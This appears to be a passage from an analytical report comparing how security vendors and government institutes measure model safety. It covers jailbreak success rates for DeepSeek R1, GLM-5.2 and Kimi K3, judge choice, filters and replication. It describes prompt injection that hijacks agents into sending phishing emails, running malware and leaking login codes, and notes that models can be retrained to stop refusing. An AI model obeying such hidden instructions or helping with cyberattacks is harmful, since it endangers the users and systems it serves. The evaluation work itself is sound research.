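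The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. They recommend that testers report the judge's accuracy separately for each model, which Enkrypt didn't do for R1 or Pixtral.

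### What other tests of R1 found

Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested R1 with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania. Cisco took 50 random prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. R1 failed on all 50. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1, failed on 26%, according to Fortune (2025). That makes the multiplier just under 4, though with only 50 prompts it could plausibly be from 2.5 to 7. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives rates of 36% to 96% for the other four models, so R1 was barely worse than the weakest of them.

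Academics at two Spanish universities got a result closer to Enkrypt's. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues sent 1,260 unsafe prompts to each model and confirmed 151 unsafe answers from R1 and 15 from OpenAI's o3-mini, a 10-fold difference. They had early access to o3-mini through OpenAI's safety testing programme.

However, their "R1" was the 70B version, a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. OpenAI's filter also blocked 565 of the prompts, apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the researchers counted these as safe. If o3-mini had answered a tenth of the blocked prompts unsafely, the multiplier would have been about 2.

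DeepSeek published its own safety tests in an expanded version of its R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which appeared in *Nature* after peer review. The company wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. It reported that GPT-4o agreed with people on more than 95% of a sample. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks added to the questions. It also ran HarmBench, and tested R1 with and without the filter from its own service.

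| Test | R1's rate | Comparison model | Its rate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt, harmful output | 45% | o1 | About 4% | 11 |
| Cisco, HarmBench with jailbreaks | 100% | o1-preview | 26% | 3.8 |
| Arrieta and colleagues, 70B version | 12.0% | o3-mini with OpenAI's filter | 1.2% | 10 |
| DeepSeek, plain questions | 25.2% | o1 | 9.0% | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek, jailbreaks | 85.9% | o1 | 12.1% | 7.1 |
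| DeepSeek, jailbreaks, R1 with filter | 4.3% | o1 | 12.1% | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek, HarmBench | 65% | o1 | 16% | 4.1 |

Without DeepSeek's filter, R1 did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models in all of these tests. DeepSeek's own results are especially persuasive because the company had an incentive to make R1 look safe, yet reported that jailbreaks worked 86% of the time. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, later found rates of 94% for R1 and 8% for the comparison models, though it tested a newer version of R1 against a different set of models.

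The tests differ much more on the size of the gap. Without the filter, the multipliers range from 2.8 to 11 (Enkrypt's). Some of this variation comes from differences in the attacks. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), an academic evaluation, found that DeepSeek's models handled direct harmful requests well but were easy to jailbreak. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator TrustLLM Benchmark* (2025), which measures safety more broadly than attack success rates do, scores R1 at 0.61 and OpenAI's o3 at 0.65 out of 1.

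The near match between Cisco's 3.8 and DeepSeek's 4.1 is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Cisco and DeepSeek both used HarmBench, a name that covers tests with different attacks and judges. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, the original test uses 16 attack methods, while a Stanford leaderboard sends the requests directly and uses a different judge. DeepSeek also attributed R1's poor score partly to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which have little to do with danger.

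The results agree better when R1 is compared with GPT-4o. Enkrypt's multiplier was 2.5. DeepSeek's figures give 1.1 for plain questions and 2.8 for jailbreaks. Arrieta and colleagues had earlier tested GPT-4o with the same prompts they used on R1. Their automated judge flagged 79 of GPT-4o's answers and 161 of R1's, a multiplier of 2.0. GPT-4o fails more often than o1, so a few extra failures change its multiplier less. Enkrypt would have been safer publicising "up to about three times worse than GPT-4o" than "11 times worse than o1".

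With DeepSeek's filter, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than o1 did, though it also rejected 87% of them outright. DeepSeek's figures for o1 include any filter that OpenAI applies, so the comparison without DeepSeek's filter is between a model alone and a complete service. That comparison is fair for a business planning to run R1 on its own computers without a filter, but not for someone using DeepSeek's app. The filter's effect also supports Enkrypt's advice to add guardrails, whatever the right multiplier is.

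### Why the multipliers remain unreplicated

No exact replication of any Enkrypt multiplier has turned up. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) cites Enkrypt's R1 findings as earlier work but uses its own Chinese benchmark. The other tests of R1 also used different prompts, and most used different comparison models.

The multipliers are therefore unreplicated, but no one has repeated Enkrypt's procedure and got a clearly different result. Cisco's multiplier of about 4 doesn't refute Enkrypt's 11, and the 10-fold result from Arrieta and colleagues doesn't confirm it, because both groups measured something different from what Enkrypt measured.

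Nobody outside Enkrypt can properly rerun the test without the prompts. A researcher who wrote new ones and got a multiplier of 5 wouldn't know whether Enkrypt had made a mistake or the new prompts were easier for o1 to refuse. Enkrypt could blame the new prompts, so its multiplier is very hard to disprove. The researcher would also need the attack software, the judging rules and the exact model versions. OpenAI and Anthropic control access to the comparison models and can withdraw old versions.

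Enkrypt could allow some checking without publishing dangerous material. It could give the weapons prompts privately to a trusted laboratory and publish the bias prompts, since a question about two job applicants wouldn't help an attacker. Arrieta and colleagues published their test prompts and the models' answers, so readers can recheck the judging and send the same prompts to other models. In their CBRN study, Kumar and colleagues at Enkrypt kept their own 200 prompts private but also used 180 from FORTRESS, a benchmark released by the data company Scale AI, so outsiders can check part of the work.

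## How government institutes test models

Government institutes such as CAISI (part of NIST) in the United States and UK AISI in Britain test some of the same models as the security vendors but don't sell guardrails. CAISI explains its methods more fully than Enkrypt does, but it also keeps prompts secret and publishes results as multipliers.

### CAISI's figures for DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), 13 of which measured performance rather than safety.

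In the best-known safety result, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The ratio of about 12 is close to Enkrypt's 11 for the original R1, but it does not replicate Enkrypt's result.

CAISI's gap is also harder to attribute to the choice of metric. Comparing refusal rates instead of failure rates shrinks Enkrypt's gap from 11-fold to 1.7-fold. It slightly widens CAISI's gap, to 15-fold, because the American models refused 92% of requests and R1-0528 refused 6%.

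The other safety result concerns agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. Agents built on R1-0528 were "12 times more likely" than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST's release gives no success rates, so the 12 could mean 96% against 8% or 12% against 1%. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that on one task, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests and the American models did so in 4%, a ratio of about 9 to 1.

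Ticong also gave ranges for the jailbreak tests, 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. These presumably come from a different breakdown of the results, since NIST's 94% is just below the DeepSeek range. DeepSeek's rate could be anywhere from 8 to 20 times the American models' rate, depending on which ends of the ranges a reader compares.

CAISI chose R1-0528, which it considered DeepSeek's most secure model, for both headline comparisons. This choice favours DeepSeek, whereas Enkrypt publicised the comparison that made R1 look worst. But CAISI's release combines the American models' results into a single figure, which hides any differences between them.

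In its full report, CAISI warned that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and said it wasn't asserting any model's superiority, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. NIST left both caveats out of its release but included a statement from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that the report was clear that "American AI dominates". Enkrypt's press release similarly left out context that its report had given for its findings on bias.

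Journalists also misreported some of the government's figures. NIST wrote that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. MeriTalk reversed the comparison and reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more, but the correct figure would be about 54%.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI gave a fuller account of its safety tests in July 2026 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, which covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The testers wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. Each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many security tasks can also be done for legitimate reasons. The testers sent the requests first without jailbreaks and then with them, and other AI models judged whether the answers fully complied.

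CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the most effective one for each model. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do than using the same jailbreak on every model, and it avoids overstating the safety of a model whose developer had trained it against one well-known jailbreak.

However, picking the best of 30 jailbreaks can exaggerate success. If each jailbreak independently worked 10% of the time, the best of them would have about a 90% chance of scoring 20% or more on 30 requests through luck alone. CAISI avoided this problem in its hijacking tests by using one set of tasks to choose the best of 31 public attacks and another set to measure how well it worked. It doesn't mention doing this for the jailbreaks.

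CAISI also measured how detailed each answer was by counting keywords that a useful answer would include. A jailbroken model may agree to help and then write something vague or confused. This happened with GLM-5.2, whose answers often became less detailed under the best jailbreak. A plain success rate like Enkrypt's can't detect this loss of detail. The keyword count doesn't show whether an answer is correct, though, and CAISI states that its biology test doesn't measure accuracy.

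The results were mixed:

- GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak.
- It never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws, where nothing in the wording was overtly malicious.
- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.
- None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

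A label like "cyber safety" can hide large differences between tests. GLM-5.2 would have looked cautious in a report based only on the 30 requests, but would have seemed to have no safeguards at all in one based only on the ten tasks. CAISI reported both results and called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". It also hedged its favourable findings, writing that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models.

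CAISI listed the model settings it used and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, in science and mathematics, to check that it had set the model up properly. A faulty setup can make a model look worse than it is. The check covered only the model's abilities, because Z.ai hadn't published any safeguard results to compare with.

The capability and hijacking charts have error bars, but CAISI mentions none for the refusal rates. This matters a lot because a model that complied with none of the 30 cyber requests could still have a true compliance rate of up to about 11%. The cyber, biology and hijacking test sets are also private, so outsiders can't repeat those tests exactly. But CAISI does disclose the number of cyber requests and how it chose the jailbreaks, so readers can judge its results better than those in Enkrypt's R1 report.

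### Complete services against bare models

CAISI didn't test the Chinese and American models under the same conditions. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models and ran them on its own servers with no added filters. It accessed the closed American models through their developers' services and, for the safety tests, left on the "system-level safeguards", the filters that developers place around a model. CAISI warned that tests through the Chinese developers' own services might give different results, especially for safety.

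A developer's filter could make a large difference to a model's safety results, as it did when DeepSeek tested R1 with and without its own. CAISI's results may therefore greatly understate the safety of a Chinese model that people use through its developer's app.

CAISI defends this approach by saying that people use open-weight models the same way when they host them themselves. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to stop it refusing requests, so CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse one. Nobody can retrain a closed model this way without obtaining its parameters.

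For the capability tests, CAISI turned off the American models' outer filters to measure the most the models could do. The public can't get these versions. An institute with this access can distinguish what a model can do from what its developer allows, while Enkrypt had to test Pixtral-Large through a service that any customer could rent.

### How independent is CAISI?

CAISI doesn't profit when a model fails, but it works for a government that wants American companies to beat foreign competitors. It evaluated DeepSeek's models in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. NIST described the task as comparing American and "adversary" AI.

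Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He accepted in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak, but put this down to less spending on safety training. He objected that CAISI used private benchmarks, which nobody else can check, and did not test American models for American bias. He also argued that it had conflated the risk of sending data to DeepSeek's servers with the much smaller privacy risk of running a downloaded model.

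Hartford has a stake in the argument too, since he makes "uncensored" models that refuse very little. His complaint that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models is partly wrong, because gpt-oss is an open-weight model, but he is right that Meta's Llama and Mistral's models were missing. He still raises a good question, because if open models in general are easy to jailbreak, DeepSeek's nationality does little to explain its results. A separate result for gpt-oss would help to show whether they are, but NIST's release doesn't include one.

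His point about private benchmarks applies equally to Enkrypt. Secrecy is better justified in CAISI's capability tests, because a developer could train a model on published questions and inflate its score.

CAISI's later work weakens a simple charge of bias. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) found that the model was cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop those on which DeepSeek did well. It concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, compared with about two months based on DeepSeek's own figures.

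Even so, CAISI had some room to choose what to emphasise. To illustrate its disagreement with DeepSeek, it charted benchmarks from its set on which V4 Pro lagged. CAISI also published its full table, so readers could see that V4 Pro did better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on others, such as a mathematics test where V4 Pro scored 97% and Opus 4.6 scored 92%. The evaluation also covered ability and cost, so it is weak evidence of whether CAISI's safety tests are fair. The good hijacking results for GLM-5.2 are better evidence.

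The choice of which models to test is a more serious problem. Since the centre became CAISI in June 2025, all the model assessments in NIST's list of its publications have focused on Chinese models. They include American models for comparison, so a business choosing between two American models would learn only what CAISI needed to compare them with a Chinese one.

### Reported limits on publication in 2026

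In June 2026 the White House reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing its test results on advanced models. In a letter to two senior White House officials, the Republican senator Ted Budd cited The Wall Street Journal's reporting on this and asked them to let CAISI continue its work and, where possible, publish it (Budd, 2026). He noted that an executive order of 2 June had directed the Treasury and two security agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Under that order, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

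Budd wasn't asking for neutrality between countries. Part of his case was that CAISI's publications help businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

CAISI continued to publish some assessments after the reported White House order. It released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July (NIST, 2026), and assessments of two more Chinese models followed. The order may have covered only American models, the White House may have withdrawn it, or the press may have overstated it.

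The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It used that name in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). An executive order in September 2026 introduced "super intelligence" as the government's term, and other agencies, including NASA, also changed their wording.

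### UK AISI and the joint test of Kimi K3

A government institute can make its results more credible by testing with a foreign institute, because the two answer to different governments. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results on 23 July 2026. That was a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot was due to make it available for download.

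In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested how well the model could carry out cyberattacks and whether its safeguards would stop it. One test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting any of this.

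The institutes then said the result might overstate the danger because the simulated network had no defenders, set off no alarms and contained a route deliberately built in for the attacker. Enkrypt's R1 report has no comparable discussion of how its tests differ from real misuse.

Even careful tests can give different scores for the same model. The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, a public test of how well models build software attacks. CAISI's report, published six days earlier, gives 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The institutes don't explain the difference, which may come from a change in the set-up. The difference hardly affects their conclusions, but a shift of this size would have a much larger effect on a multiplier with a small denominator.

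### Vendors and institutes compared

The table compares Enkrypt's 2025 reports with CAISI's published work.

| | Enkrypt AI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Sales of testing, guardrails and monitoring | Public money |
| Main outside pressure | Customers and publicity | Government policy towards China |
| Model access | Pixtral through ordinary commercial services; not stated for R1 | Downloaded models, plus American models with outer filters switched off |
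| Disclosure | Success rates, with few details of the R1 method | Settings, attack selection and some error bars |
| Safety prompts | Private | Private |
| Time from release to publication | 11 days for R1 | 7 days for Kimi K3, 31 for GLM-5.2, 8 months for R1 |
| Coverage | Rankings of more than 200 models | A few models, mostly Chinese |
| Accountable to | Owners and customers | Ministers and Congress |

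Speed is no longer a clear advantage for vendors. CAISI took eight months to publish on R1, and many businesses had already decided whether to use the model by then. But the institutes published their Kimi K3 assessment faster than Enkrypt published its R1 report, by running only a few tests and calling the results preliminary.

The vendors' best argument is still that they cover more models than the government institutes do. CAISI and UK AISI are unlikely to assess the smaller models on Enkrypt's list, and CAISI hasn't published a full safety comparison of the American models that most Western businesses use.

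Government institutes and vendors are accountable in different ways. A senator can write to the White House about CAISI, and voters can eventually replace the officials who oversee it. Those officials can also tell CAISI what to test and may be able to stop it from publishing. Enkrypt does not face that pressure, but nobody outside the company can require it to explain a multiplier. Neither type of tester discloses conflicts of interest well. Enkrypt and UK AISI both scored zero for integrity on the audit card scale.

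Government institutes also sometimes work with security vendors. CAISI has studied agent hijacking through a red-teaming competition with Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security products. Such a partnership gives an institute access to more attackers, but it also gives the company some official prestige.

### What a paid tester can do to be credible

A tester can take money from a developer and still protect its findings from the developer's influence. DeepSeek commissioned a safety evaluation of a later version of V4 Pro from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation that also does consulting. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself. DeepSeek couldn't review, revise or veto the findings, and the two had agreed in advance on a fee that didn't depend on the results.

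These terms deal with the most obvious ways for a customer to buy a good result. They differ sharply from the confidential testing Enkrypt offers developers. A tester that hopes for more work from DeepSeek may still be reluctant to embarrass it, but readers know who paid and on what terms, and can discount the findings accordingly.

Enkrypt's position is different because Mistral and DeepSeek didn't commission its reports. Its conflict of interest comes from the products it sells to everyone else, so a fixed fee wouldn't solve it. It would help more if Enkrypt committed to its comparison models before running the tests, as CAISI committed to its benchmarks before testing V4 Pro. Enkrypt then couldn't choose the models after seeing which gave the larger number.
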